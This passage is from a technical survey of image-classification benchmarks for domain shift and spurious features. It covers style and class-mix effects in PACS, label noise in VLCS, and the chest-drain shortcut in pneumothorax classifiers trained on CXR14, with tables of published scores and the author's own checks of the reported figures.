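Style predicts class poorly in PACS. Guessing the most common class in each style would be correct for 2,154 of the 9,991 pictures (21.6%), whereas in Waterbirds the background alone predicts the label of 95% of the training pictures. PACS therefore has no minority groups like those in Waterbirds to upweight.

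The misleading features in PACS are colours and textures. A giraffe's brown patches are visible in photographs and in most paintings and cartoons, so using them helps ERM reduce its training error. A pencil sketch may show only the outline, so when sketches are the test domain, cues that worked throughout training can be missing. This is mostly a diversity shift, in which non-causal features appear in only one of the training and test sets. When paintings are the test domain, colour and texture are still present but look different.

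*Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization* (2020) offers some evidence that texture matters. Its method adds training pictures redrawn in other styles, which changes their colours and textures but largely keeps the shapes. The improvement was largest when sketches were the test domain. Styles taken from the training domains worked about as well as styles from a separate collection of paintings. Neither source shows the network any sketches, so the method probably helps by making texture a less reliable cue.

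The mix of classes changes between styles too. Houses make up 2% of the sketches but at least 8% of the pictures in the other three styles. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, separate this effect from the change in appearance. They prove that the expected loss in an unseen domain is at most

$$R_{\text{train}}+\sum_c\big|\pi_{\text{test}}(c)-\pi_{\text{train}}(c)\big|\,R_{\text{train},c}+L\sum_c\pi_{\text{test}}(c)\,W_1\big(P_{\text{test},c},P_{\text{train},c}\big).$$

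Here $\pi(c)$ is the share of class $c$, $R_{\text{train}}$ is the expected loss in the training domains, and $R_{\text{train},c}$ is the same loss for class $c$ alone. $P_c$ is the distribution of the network's features for that class, $W_1$ is a distance between two distributions, and $L$ limits how fast the loss can change with the features. The first sum accounts for the mix of classes and the second for their appearance.

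For houses, the two shares differ by at least 0.06, but the formula multiplies this difference by the loss on houses in the training styles. That loss is small if the network classifies painted, drawn and photographed houses well. So in PACS, the change in appearance probably matters much more than the change in class frequencies.

### Pretraining leakage

Since 2017, researchers using PACS have mostly started from networks pretrained on ImageNet's labeled photographs, first AlexNet and later ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. When photographs are the held-out style, a network may score well because of what it learned from ImageNet, even if it learned little of use from the paintings, cartoons and sketches. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a leak of information about the test data.

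They compared two ways of training an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM. One trains only the last layer and leaves the ImageNet features unchanged, while the other trains the whole network. They also measured how far each style is from ImageNet with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a standard network computes for two sets of images. A higher FID means the sets are less alike.

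| Held-out style | Last layer only | Whole network | Difference (points) | FID to ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 97.7% | 97.4% | +0.3 | 104 |
| Art painting | 71.8% | 86.1% | −14.3 | 128 |
| Cartoon | 53.8% | 80.4% | −26.6 | 149 |
| Sketch | 45.9% | 77.1% | −31.2 | 210 |

Training the whole network on the other three styles, rather than using the original ImageNet features, made effectively no difference to the photo score but raised the sketch score by 31 points. The leak therefore seems to affect mainly the photo score, which is a quarter of the PACS average, while the sketch score still depends heavily on what the network learns from the other styles.

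Yu and colleagues recommend starting from random weights or from self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from images without their labels. PACS is too small for training from random weights, so self-supervised weights are the practical choice. The recommendation is based partly on results from OfficeHome, a dataset of 65 classes in four styles. With ordinary ImageNet weights, training only the last layer gave 67.9% on OfficeHome, and training the whole network gave 65.5%. With weights from MoCo-v2, a self-supervised method, training only the last layer gave 43.4%, and training the whole network gave 57.3%.

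This reversal is weaker evidence than it may seem, because training only the last layer also does badly when the starting features are poorly suited to classification. With SimCLR-v2, another self-supervised method, training only the last layer reached 7.5% on OfficeHome, while training the whole network reached 53.8%. A self-supervised network has also seen the ImageNet photographs, though without their labels. Yu and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that training the whole network can damage good pretrained features, so training only the last layer may do better for reasons besides overlap with the test data. The FID figures are better evidence, because the advantage of training the whole network grows steadily as the styles get further from ImageNet.

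On PACS, the switch to MoCo-v2 weights lowered ERM's average only slightly, from 85.5% to 84.1%, compared with a drop from 66.5% to 57.3% on OfficeHome. The ranking of ten algorithms over five datasets changed more. RSC, which suppresses a network's dominant features during training, rose from seventh to second, and Fishr fell from third to eighth. SWAD, which averages the weights from many points in a training run, stayed first. PACS alone is weak evidence for such changes, because RSC beat ERM there by 1.8 points and the reported margin of error on RSC's score was 1.9.

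The stronger argument for self-supervised weights is that they gave rankings closer to those from random weights, which involve no pretraining and so no leakage from it. The rank correlation with those from random weights was about 0.6 for two kinds of self-supervised weights and 0.26 for ordinary ImageNet weights. Yu and colleagues could make this comparison only on datasets large enough to train a model from scratch.

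Holding sketches out of the PACS training data does not make them an unseen style for models trained on captioned images from the web, such as OpenAI's CLIP. Sketches are fairly new to a network trained on ImageNet, which is mostly photographs, but a web-scale collection almost certainly includes drawings, cartoons and paintings, often with captions that name what they show. It may even include some of the PACS pictures, since Li and colleagues used Google Images as a source.

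Yu and colleagues agree that anyone who only wants high accuracy should still use the best pretrained weights available. But a researcher testing whether a training method helps a network generalise needs weights that have less in common with the test data.

### Testing on two styles at once

Second, Yu and colleagues recommend testing each trained model on more than one unseen domain. They are concerned about oracle model selection, which means choosing settings by their accuracy on the test data. DomainBed's standard procedure makes this harder, but it requires training 60 networks per algorithm for each held-out domain. Researchers also still choose the range of settings to search, and they may already know what works on the test domain.

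It is harder to find settings that happen to suit several test domains than just one. Yu and colleagues tested this on NICO++, which has photographs of objects in six kinds of surroundings. In one half of their experiment, choosing settings by test accuracy inflated the score by 1.26 points with one test domain and 0.84 with two. In the other half, the figures were 0.49 and 0.23. They kept the usual leave-one-domain-out procedure for PACS because it has only four domains.

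Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, train on two PACS styles and test on the other two, which gives six possible splits. The table compares ERM with their own method.

| Training styles | Test styles | ERM | Cheng and Li's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art, cartoon | Photo, sketch | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| Art, photo | Cartoon, sketch | 72.3% | 86.9% |
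| Art, sketch | Cartoon, photo | 90.7% | 96.4% |
| Cartoon, photo | Art, sketch | 83.5% | 89.9% |
| Cartoon, sketch | Art, photo | 84.8% | 88.9% |
| Photo, sketch | Art, cartoon | 83.0% | 94.9% |
| Mean | | 83.5% | 91.4% |

ERM does worst when it trains on paintings and photographs, the two styles with the richest colour and shading, and is tested on cartoons and sketches. Its score rises by 18 points when sketches replace photographs in training and it is tested on cartoons and photographs. Part of this gain must come from the easier test set. An average over two styles can also hide low accuracy on one of them. If ERM classified 97% of the photographs correctly in the first split, its accuracy on sketches would be only about 76%.

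Cheng and Li's method divides a network's features into segments and tests each one by swapping in values from other pictures. A segment is necessary if replacing it tends to spoil correct predictions, and sufficient if predictions tend to stay correct when everything else is replaced. The method then trains a new classifier on the segments that score best on both counts in every training domain. IRM and GroupDRO had means of 80.6% and 80.4%, both below ERM. Cheng and Li claim the best result on all six splits, but in their own table MMD, an older method, scores higher on the first, 92.6% to 91.4%. The means are not comparable with leave-one-domain-out scores, which come from training on three styles.

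### Recent scores and the networks behind them

The highest recent PACS scores depend heavily on the backbone, the pretrained network that a method builds on. Chen and Seghouane's method, PP-CPCNet, looks for directions of feature variation that all the training domains share. They tested it on several backbones. In the table, DeiT-B is a vision transformer, and VMamba-B is a state-space model, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

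| Method and backbone | Photo | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, AlexNet (2017) | 87.7% | 63.3% | 63.1% | 54.1% | 67.1% |
| ERM, ResNet-50 (DomainBed) | 97.2% | 84.7% | 80.8% | 79.3% | 85.5% |
| ERM, ResNet-50 (2026 rerun) | 94.7% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 77.4% | 84.1% |
| PP-CPCNet, ResNet-50 (2026) | 95.8% | 84.4% | 80.8% | 79.2% | 85.1% |
| PP-CPCNet, DeiT-B (2026) | 99.3% | 91.4% | 85.4% | 82.1% | 89.5% |
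| PP-CPCNet, VMamba-B (2026) | 99.8% | 93.6% | 91.7% | 86.4% | 92.9% |

PP-CPCNet's average rose by 7.8 points when the backbone changed from ResNet-50 to VMamba-B. The larger network also trained for twice as many steps, so the backbone may not account for the whole gain. On ResNet-50, the method beat ERM by 1.0 point in the same set of experiments but scored slightly below the ERM average from DomainBed, so whether it improves on ERM depends on the baseline.

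In 2017, Li and colleagues' method scored 69.2% on PACS with AlexNet, about two points more than ERM. Replacing AlexNet with a ResNet-50 later improved plain ERM by 18 points overall and by 25 points on sketches.

The 2026 score of 92.9% does not improve on the best 2024 result that Chen and Seghouane list, 93.0% for DGMamba-B, another state-space model. Both models classify 99.8% of the photographs correctly, so further gains have to come from the other three styles, of which sketches are still the hardest for both. The comparison does not include image-text models like CLIP, which may well score higher, but it would be harder to tell how much of their scores comes from generalising to a new style.

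## VLCS: the same objects from four photo collections

VLCS takes its name from VOC2007, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09, four collections of ordinary photographs of everyday objects. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, found that such collections differ more than they appear to, so a classifier trained on some of them may not work well on the others.

### Telling photo collections apart

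Torralba and Efros drew 1,000 random pictures from each of twelve image datasets, including the sources of VLCS, and trained a simple classifier to identify which dataset a picture came from. On new pictures, the best version was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Its accuracy was still rising at the largest training set they tried.

Much of this could come from subject matter, since some datasets contain more city scenes and others more countryside or single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test on cars cropped from five datasets, again including the four in VLCS. The classifier was still right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech101 mostly shows cars from the side, VOC2007 has more unusual angles, and LabelMe often has small objects hiding part of the car.

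They also tested whether a classifier trained to recognise cars in one dataset could recognise them in another. Each classifier learned from 500 pictures with a car and 2,000 without, then ranked 50 test pictures with a car and 1,000 without. The score is average precision, which is 100% for a perfect ranking and about 5% for a random one. These are the results for the four VLCS collections.

| Trained on | Tested on VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
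|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 35.2% | 25.5% | 44.2% | 10.1% |
| LabelMe | 16.7% | 34.0% | 43.6% | 14.7% |
| Caltech101 | 19.5% | 31.1% | 96.9% | 7.5% |
| SUN09 | 16.3% | 29.5% | 16.9% | 28.2% |

Over all six datasets in this experiment, the average score was 53.4% on a classifier's own dataset and 27.5% on the others.

Part of any such drop depends on how hard the test pictures are. The VOC2007 classifier scored higher on Caltech101 than on VOC2007, presumably because Caltech101's photographs are easy. Comparing different classifiers on the same test pictures is fairer. On VOC2007, training on another collection roughly halved the score, but on LabelMe the Caltech101 classifier came within three points of the LabelMe classifier.

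Extra training data from another collection makes up for the differences between collections only slowly. Torralba and Efros estimated that one LabelMe car example was worth 0.26 of a VOC2007 car example when training a detector for VOC2007. They calculated that improving that detector by about 10 points would take some 50,000 LabelMe car examples.

Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, proposed an early debiasing method for this problem. It splits a classifier's weights for dataset $i$ into two parts:

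$$w_i=w_{\text{vw}}+\Delta_i$$

All datasets share the "visual world" weights $w_{\text{vw}}$, and each dataset $i$ also has its own bias vector $\Delta_i$. A classifier for a new dataset would use only the shared weights.

### Five classes in unequal numbers

Fang, Xu and Rockmore (2013) assembled VLCS for *Unbiased Metric Learning*, which combined several datasets with images from the web to reduce bias towards any one source. VLCS keeps five kinds of object that its four collections share. The counts below come from *Noise-Aware Generalization* (Wang, Liu and Plummer, 2025).

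| Collection | Birds | Cars | Chairs | Dogs | People | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 237 | 123 | 118 | 67 | 870 | 1,415 |
| LabelMe | 80 | 1,209 | 89 | 43 | 1,238 | 2,659 |
| SUN09 | 21 | 933 | 1,036 | 31 | 1,265 | 3,286 |
| VOC2007 | 330 | 699 | 428 | 420 | 1,499 | 3,376 |

The usual totals are slightly lower for LabelMe (2,656) and SUN09 (3,282, with 20 birds and 1,264 people), which makes 10,729 photographs in all.

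People are the largest class in every collection, so a program that always answers "person" does fairly well. The next table compares that program's accuracy with the results Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report for ERM with a ResNet-50.

| Held-out collection | Always "person" | ERM | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 61.5% | 97.7% | 36.2 |
| LabelMe | 46.6% | 64.3% | 17.7 |
| SUN09 | 38.5% | 73.4% | 34.9 |
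| VOC2007 | 44.4% | 74.6% | 30.2 |
| Average | 47.7% | 77.5% | 29.8 |

ERM's 64.3% on LabelMe is much less impressive given a baseline of 46.6%. On Caltech101, ERM misclassifies only about 33 photographs, so further improvements in the average must come almost entirely from the other three collections.

As in PACS, rare classes barely affect the score. A model that misclassified every bird and dog in SUN09 would lose only 0.4 points on the VLCS average.

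A difference in class mix can mislead a classifier even if the objects look the same in every collection. Chairs make up 32% of SUN09 but only 9% of the other three collections combined. Suppose a SUN09 photograph shows a person beside a chair, with equally strong visual evidence for both labels. "Person" is 5.7 times as likely as "chair" under the class mix of the other three collections, but only 1.2 times as likely under that of SUN09.

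The class mix probably matters more in VLCS than in PACS. In the bound from Yeom and colleagues, the effect of the class mix depends on the training loss for each class, and that loss is harder to reduce when many photographs fit two labels, as they do in VLCS.

### Photographs that fit more than one label

Wang and colleagues also counted the photographs whose labels they considered noisy. They found 1 in Caltech101, 479 in VOC2007 (14%), 1,402 in SUN09 (43%) and 1,589 in LabelMe (60%). They describe the problems in short remarks and give no precise rule, so the counts are only a rough guide.

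Most of these labels are incomplete rather than plainly wrong. A photograph labelled "person" may also show a car, or the person may be a tiny figure in the distance. If all 1,589 LabelMe labels were wrong, a model that recognised every object correctly would score about 40% there, well below ERM's 64.3%.

The collections seem to label mixed scenes differently. In LabelMe, 924 of the 1,238 "person" photographs have noisy labels, and over 80% of those contain cars, so about 60% of all "person" photographs also show a car. In VOC2007, only 61 of the 1,499 "person" photographs have noisy labels, while 133 "car" photographs do, mostly because they contain a person. A street scene with a car and a person is therefore more likely to be labelled "car" in VOC2007, and probably "person" in LabelMe. A model trained on VOC2007 could recognise both objects perfectly and still give the wrong answer on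 LabelMe.

This limits the accuracy models can reach by recognising objects. As a rough illustration, suppose every photograph with a noisy label shows two of the five classes, and a model must guess which one the label names. A perfect recogniser would then score about 70% on LabelMe, 79% on SUN09, 93% on VOC2007 and 100% on Caltech101, an average of 85%. ERM would be within six points of the limit on LabelMe and SUN09, but 18 points below it on VOC2007. The real limits are probably higher, because many of these photographs have an obvious main subject.

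Noisy labels can also do harm during training. In *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization*, Lu and Wang (2025) changed 25% of the training labels in PACS. As training continued, accuracy on the unseen style gradually fell, but accuracy on familiar styles stayed the same.

Methods for finding wrong labels may not help with VLCS. UNICON, one such method, treats examples with a high loss as probably mislabelled, but a high loss can also mean that a collection is harder to learn. When Wang and colleagues ran it on VLCS, most of the photographs it accepted as clean came from LabelMe, and it rejected most of SUN09, although LabelMe had more noisy labels by their count.

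JTT could make the opposite mistake, because the errors it upweights would probably include many photographs with ambiguous labels.

DL4ND, Wang and colleagues' method, uses the differences between collections to correct the training labels. After brief ordinary training, it splits the examples into low-loss and high-loss sets. It averages the network's features over the low-loss examples of each class in each collection, then gives every high-loss photograph the label of the closest average from a different collection. The reasoning is that two photographs from one collection may look alike because of their backgrounds, while a match across collections is more likely to depend on the object.

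### Scores from 2025

Wang and colleagues tested DL4ND and several other methods on VLCS. All of them started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Method | Accuracy on unseen collections |
|---|---|
| VREx | 84.4% |
| ERM | 84.6% |
| Fishr | 85.8% |
| SWAD | 86.2% |
| ERM++ (ERM with a better-tuned training procedure) | 86.6% |
| DL4ND | 86.8% |
| SAGM and SWAD combined | 87.7% |
| ERM++ with DL4ND | 89.0% |

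SAGM, like SWAD, looks for solutions where small changes to the network's weights barely affect the loss.

ERM's score here is 7.1 points higher than the average that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report for the same type of network. This is larger than the range of scores in the table, so the choice of baseline matters even more than on PACS. The best score is above the 85% from the rough calculation, which suggests that models can do better than chance on many of the ambiguous photographs.

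Correcting the training labels raised ERM++'s score by 2.4 points, to 89.0%. The score was 87.6% when DL4ND compared photographs only within their own collection, so more than half of the improvement depended on comparing photographs from different collections.

Smaller gains are harder to interpret. A one-point gain in the VLCS average can come from a four-point gain on a single collection. In LabelMe, that is about 106 photographs, and 15 times that many have noisy labels. A method could gain that point by answering "person" more often for street scenes, without getting better at recognising people or cars. A gain this small could also be due to chance, since the standard errors that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give for ERM range from 0.4 points on Caltech101 to 1.3 on VOC2007. A gain of a point or less on VLCS is therefore weak evidence of better generalisation unless it persists over many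 runs and appears on several collections.

Wang and colleagues also cite work that attributes the high VLCS scores of large image-text models mostly to pretraining leakage.

### Context changes more than style

The domains in VLCS are harder to tell apart than those in PACS, according to *Bringing Equity to Classification* (2023). This fits Li and colleagues' estimate that domain shift reduces accuracy about half as much on VLCS as on PACS. Colour and texture remain useful cues in all four collections.

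The collections in VLCS differ mainly in how objects are framed and what appears around them. A visible car is evidence against the label "person" in VOC2007 but much weaker evidence in LabelMe, where most "person" photographs contain a car. This is a correlation shift, in which the same non-causal features appear in both sets but relate differently to the label. In this respect VLCS resembles Waterbirds more than PACS does. But its collections also differ in viewpoint and class mix, and the published estimates of shift type do not include VLCS, so it is uncertain how much of its shift is correlation shift.

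VLCS photographs have no context labels, so GroupDRO could only use combinations of class and collection as its groups. The group "person in LabelMe" would include both street scenes with cars and photographs of people alone, so upweighting it would not stop a model from associating people with streets.

VREx needs to know only which collection each image came from, but LabelMe's ambiguous labels tend to keep the loss on LabelMe high even if the model recognises the objects well. VREx may then even out the losses by doing worse on Caltech101 or VOC2007. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, VREx scored 0.2 points below ERM, but that difference is too small to show whether this happened.

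## CXR14: collapsed lungs and chest drains

Like the photographs in VLCS, the X-rays in CXR14 came without labels for the context that might mislead a classifier. One such feature is the chest drain, a tube that doctors use to treat a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). A radiologist, Luke Oakden-Rayner, later identified this feature and labelled it on part of the dataset, which made it possible to test debiasing methods on CXR14.

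### Labels from radiology reports

*ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) introduced the dataset with 108,948 frontal X-rays and labels for eight diseases. The images date from 1992 to 2015 and come from the archive of the US National Institutes of Health's hospital. The researchers soon extended the dataset to 112,120 images and 14 findings, and this version is now called CXR14 or ChestX-ray14. It has 60,412 images with none of the 14 findings. Another 5,298 images are labelled with pneumothorax, and 3,099 of those have at least one other label.

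The labels come from radiologists' reports on the images. Software searched each report for disease names and discarded any mention that was negated or uncertain. For example, the phrase "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" names three conditions that the patient does not have, but a simple text pattern may recognize only the first as negated. Wang and colleagues parsed the grammar of each sentence so that "clear of" applied to all three. In a test on reports from another collection, OpenI, their rules had a precision of 90% for pneumothorax, compared with 32% for an existing tool.

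For the 14-finding version, two annotators read 900 of the hospital's own reports. Measured against their reading, the pneumothorax labels had 94.3% precision and 98.8% recall (the share of true cases that get the label). Recall on OpenI was only 57.1%, but OpenI contains few pneumothorax cases.

These checks compare the labels with the reports, but a report can omit something visible in the image. Oakden-Rayner compared the labels with the images in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019). AuntMinnie's *Study*, a news article about his audit, quotes his conclusion that the labels' precision was "typically quite low", even after he allowed for reporting style and disagreement between observers. The two results can both be true, because software can copy a report accurately and still give the image a wrong label. Oakden-Rayner's check is more relevant to a classifier that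 receives only the image.

Other researchers have responded by relabelling images. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* (2019) describes models evaluated against the decisions of a panel of readers. In one example, the panel and the model both identified a pneumothorax that individual radiologists had missed, so a single expert's label is not fully reliable either. Health Imaging reports that Hallinan and colleagues trained pneumothorax classifiers on CXR14 with radiologists' labels, and that these classifiers did significantly better than those trained on the original labels, particularly on X-rays from other organisations.

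### How a treatment becomes a shortcut

The drain becomes a useful feature for a classifier through ordinary medical care:

1. Air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. The only sign on an X-ray may be a faint line at the edge of the lung.
2. Doctors insert a chest drain to let the air out.
3. They take more X-rays to check on the patient. If the report still mentions a pneumothorax, the image gets the pneumothorax label, although it now shows a drain as well.
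4. The training set ends up with many positive images that contain a drain and few negative ones that do. Since the tube is easier to detect than the edge of the lung, ERM makes the classifier respond to it.

A classifier could do fairly well by detecting only chest drains. Suppose 60% of the positive images and none of the negative ones show a drain. It would then have an AUC of 1 for treated patients, 0.5 for untreated patients and 0.80 overall. The ResNet-50 that Wang and colleagues trained on CXR14 also had an AUC of 0.80 for pneumothorax. We can't tell from the overall AUC whether that model relied only on drains.

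*Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) argues that a spurious feature does harm only if it is easier to learn than the real signs of the disease. The paper measures difficulty by prediction depth. At each layer of a network, an image is classified by the labels of the training images with the most similar features. The prediction depth is the first layer after which this classification no longer changes. Murali, Puli and colleagues compared two datasets with the same healthy patients. In a 121-layer network, the average prediction depth was 53 when all the sick patients had chest drains and 75 when none did.

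Murali and colleagues also found that many CXR14 images had very low prediction depths after just one pass through the training data. Heat maps showed that the network's early layers responded to drains and other irrelevant artefacts. This was not visible in the accuracy or AUC during training.

### Treated and untreated patients

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use "hidden stratification" to mean unrecognised subsets within a class that affect how well a model works. A radiologist found the drain problem by reviewing the false positives and false negatives of an existing CXR14 classifier and noticing that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set as showing a drain or not.

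Murali and colleagues later repeated the comparison with drain labels from a second classifier. To build it, they searched the reports of another X-ray collection, MIMIC-CXR, for terms such as "chest tube" and "pigtail catheter" and trained the classifier on the matching images. They then ran it on CXR14.

| Pneumothorax images | AUC, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | AUC, Murali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
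| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.74 |

In the first experiment, the AUC for all pneumothorax images was 0.87. The classifier scored a random negative image above a treated pneumothorax about 6% of the time, and above an untreated one 23% of the time. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign, so the classifier did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a regulator could approve such a model based on its overall result.

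The danger depends on how a hospital uses the classifier. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* describes a tool that moves urgent X-rays up the queue when a radiologist may not see them for hours, such as overnight. If such a tool relied on drains, it would tend to move up patients whose doctors already knew about the pneumothorax and leave some untreated patients waiting.

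Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set had a drain, but this does not fit their AUCs. If all three AUCs use the same negative images, the overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for pneumothorax images with and without drains, weighted by the share of images in each group. If 80% had drains, the overall AUC would be 0.91. The reported AUC is 0.87, which implies that about 59% had drains, close to the 60% in a validation set that later researchers used.

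Wrong labels may also explain part of the gap between treated and untreated patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues give a positive predictive value of 0.90 for images with drains and 0.60 for images without them. These figures appear to describe the labels, which would mean that 40% of the supposedly untreated cases are not pneumothoraces at all. Suppose the classifier scores those images like any other negative image. If $A$ is its AUC on the real cases and $p$ is the share of correct labels, the measured AUC is

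$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}}=p\,A+(1-p)\times 0.5.$$

This gives $A=0.95$ without a drain and $A=0.99$ with one, a much smaller gap than the measured one. The wrongly labelled images probably look more like real cases than most negatives do, so the calculation likely overstates the effect of the errors. The early-layer results are separate evidence that networks respond to drains, but the difference of 0.17 does not cleanly measure how much harm this does.

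### A debiasing benchmark with three groups

Researchers have since used Oakden-Rayner's drain labels to compare debiasing methods. Only images with a pneumothorax have these labels, so there are three groups instead of the four in Waterbirds. One validation set contains 10,714 images without a pneumothorax, 204 with a pneumothorax but no drain, and 300 with both.

The usual score is worst-group AUC. Evaluators compute one AUC for treated patients against the negatives and another for untreated patients against the same negatives, then report the lower one:

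$$\min\big\{P(s(x_{\text{drain}})>s(x_{\text{neg}})),\ P(s(x_{\text{no drain}})>s(x_{\text{neg}}))\big\}$$

Worst-group accuracy would depend heavily on the threshold for classifying an image as positive. Because about 95% of the images are negative, an ordinary threshold can give low accuracy on both positive groups even if the classifier ranks the images well.

Researchers cannot run GroupDRO on this benchmark in the usual way because the training images have no drain labels. DFR, which retrains only the last layer, needs drain labels only on validation data. The table shows DFR's results with an ImageNet-pretrained DenseNet-121.

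| First stage of training | Worst-group AUC before DFR | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.688 | 0.716 |
| ERM with equal sampling of the two classes | 0.713 | 0.725 |

Sampling the two classes equally helped almost as much as DFR, although it uses no information about drains. In the same experiments, DFR raised worst-group accuracy by 22 points on Waterbirds and 45 on CelebA. Performance on CXR14 is measured by AUC instead of accuracy, so the gains are not directly comparable, but DFR's benefit there is clearly modest.

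DFR also works differently here. On Waterbirds it balances the four groups, but CXR14 has no labelled group of patients with a drain and no pneumothorax. The version of DFR that worked best on CXR14 used all the validation data without balancing it, so it did not remove the correlation between drains and the label. The researchers aimed only to improve results for patients without drains. They reasoned that relying on drains to make predictions need not hurt the other groups, since to their knowledge no healthy patient in the dataset had one.

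That reasoning is doubtful for patients who have some other disease. Wang and colleagues' appendix includes an example report that describes a chest tube in place and no pneumothorax, for an image labeled only "infiltration". A classifier that relied on drains could easily raise a false alarm on that image. The benchmark does not label drains on negative images, so it has no separate score for such cases.

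Label errors also limit the scores. If 40% of the positive labels in the no-drain group are wrong, and a perfect classifier scores those images like other negatives, its worst-group AUC would be about 0.80. By that rough estimate, the best result in the table is within 0.08 of the limit.

Changes to the training images can matter more than DFR. In another comparison, where every model used DFR, random erasing raised worst-group AUC from about 0.70 to 0.75. Random erasing blanks out random rectangles in the training images, which may help by sometimes hiding the drain. On Waterbirds, however, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 89% to 87%.

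DivDis (Diversify and Disambiguate) is a 2022 method that can be used without knowing the spurious feature in advance. It trains one network with several final layers, called heads. Every head must fit the labelled training data, while a penalty makes their predictions on a second, unlabelled set of images less related. If one head relies on the drain, the penalty pushes another towards a different cue, ideally the lung itself. A person then labels a few images and keeps the head that does best on them.

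For this to work on pneumothorax, the unlabelled images must include enough cases where the drain and the disease do not occur together, such as untreated patients. Even then, the heads may differ in a way unrelated to drains, so whoever chooses between them still needs some reliably labelled images of untreated patients.

### Finding drains without a radiologist

Labelling drains by hand takes expert time, and researchers must first suspect that drains matter. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested whether clustering could find the problem automatically. They grouped the test images labelled with pneumothorax by the features in the network's last hidden layer, then compared a cluster where the classifier made many errors with one where it made few. Drains appeared in 17% of images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster. A person would still have to inspect the clusters to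 see how they differed. The same procedure also found no useful separation in a dataset of bone and joint X-rays.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises a general objection to this kind of clustering. Training encourages a network to discard variation that does not help predict the label, so its features may no longer contain the variation that causes the errors. This objection is probably weaker for drains, because a network that uses the drain as a shortcut has to keep it in its features. It applies more to subtle differences in how hospitals take X-rays, which can lower accuracy without helping the network predict the label.

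The drain detector that Murali and colleagues built can also label the training images, so researchers could in principle use it to define groups for GroupDRO. But the detector makes mistakes, and it works only for a shortcut that someone has already identified. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) deals with cases where hospital records lack the information needed to define groups, a problem that GroupDRO, JTT and DFR typically do not address. Its method, CAPRA, is meant to find the groups in such cases.

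Researchers often test newer methods on other medical benchmarks, so the results provide little evidence about drains. Li and colleagues tested CHORD on CheXpert, another X-ray dataset, with different groups from those in CXR14. CHORD raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 71.4% without group labels, and GroupDRO reached 74.5% with them. Average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.6% with CHORD and to 78.9% with GroupDRO. Some of the worst-group gain may come from a change in how readily the model reports a disease. That change would not affect the AUC if the scores kept the same order, so the large gain on CheXpert does not imply a similar one on CXR14.

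### How the shortcut differs from Waterbirds

The pneumothorax benchmark involves no change of domain. Its images all come from one institution, and Wang and colleagues split them at random by patient, so drains should be about as common in the test set as in the training set. The difficulty appears only when evaluators score untreated patients separately. Even a large gain on that score would not show that the classifier works at another hospital.

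CXR14 resembles Waterbirds in that evaluators score groups that are present in training. But Sagawa and colleagues created the correlation in Waterbirds by pasting birds onto backgrounds, while the one in CXR14 arose from medical care. Patients usually have a drain because they have, or recently had, a pneumothorax or another condition that needs draining. The drain is therefore evidence about the patient's history, and a classifier that uses it will often be right. But it is a spurious feature for a hospital that wants to find new cases, because those patients have not yet received a drain.

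The drain also differs from the background in Waterbirds, where land suggests a landbird as strongly as water suggests a waterbird. A drain makes pneumothorax much more likely, but its absence is weaker evidence against the disease, since roughly 20% to 40% of the positive images have no drain. A classifier has to learn something about the lung to distinguish patients with untreated pneumothorax from healthy ones, and AUCs of 0.74 and 0.77 show that the networks learned some of this.

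Chest X-rays contain other possible shortcuts besides drains. Cheplygina and colleagues (2023) illustrate three other tubes: tracheostomy, nasogastric and endotracheal. Very sick patients often have several tubes at once, and more than half of the pneumothorax images in CXR14 are also labelled with another disease. A classifier could stop using the chest drain and rely more on another tube or on signs of another disease. The benchmark's groups record only whether there is a drain, so it would detect this change only if the change lowered the AUC for patients without drains.

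## Chest X-ray models moved between hospitals

Researchers usually use a few large public collections to test how a chest X-ray classifier performs at other hospitals. The figures below come from Yang and colleagues, who also used SIIM, a smaller collection from Bethesda.

| Collection | Place | Images | Patients over 80 | No finding | Effusion | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 15.1% | 39.8% | 20.0% | 3.4% |
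| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 16.0% | 10.0% | 38.6% | 8.7% |
| CXR14 | Bethesda | 112,120 | 0.9% | 53.8% | 11.9% | 4.7% |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | 22.6% | 34.9% | 5.9% | 0.3% |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 5.1% | 41.2% | 7.5% | 0.7% |

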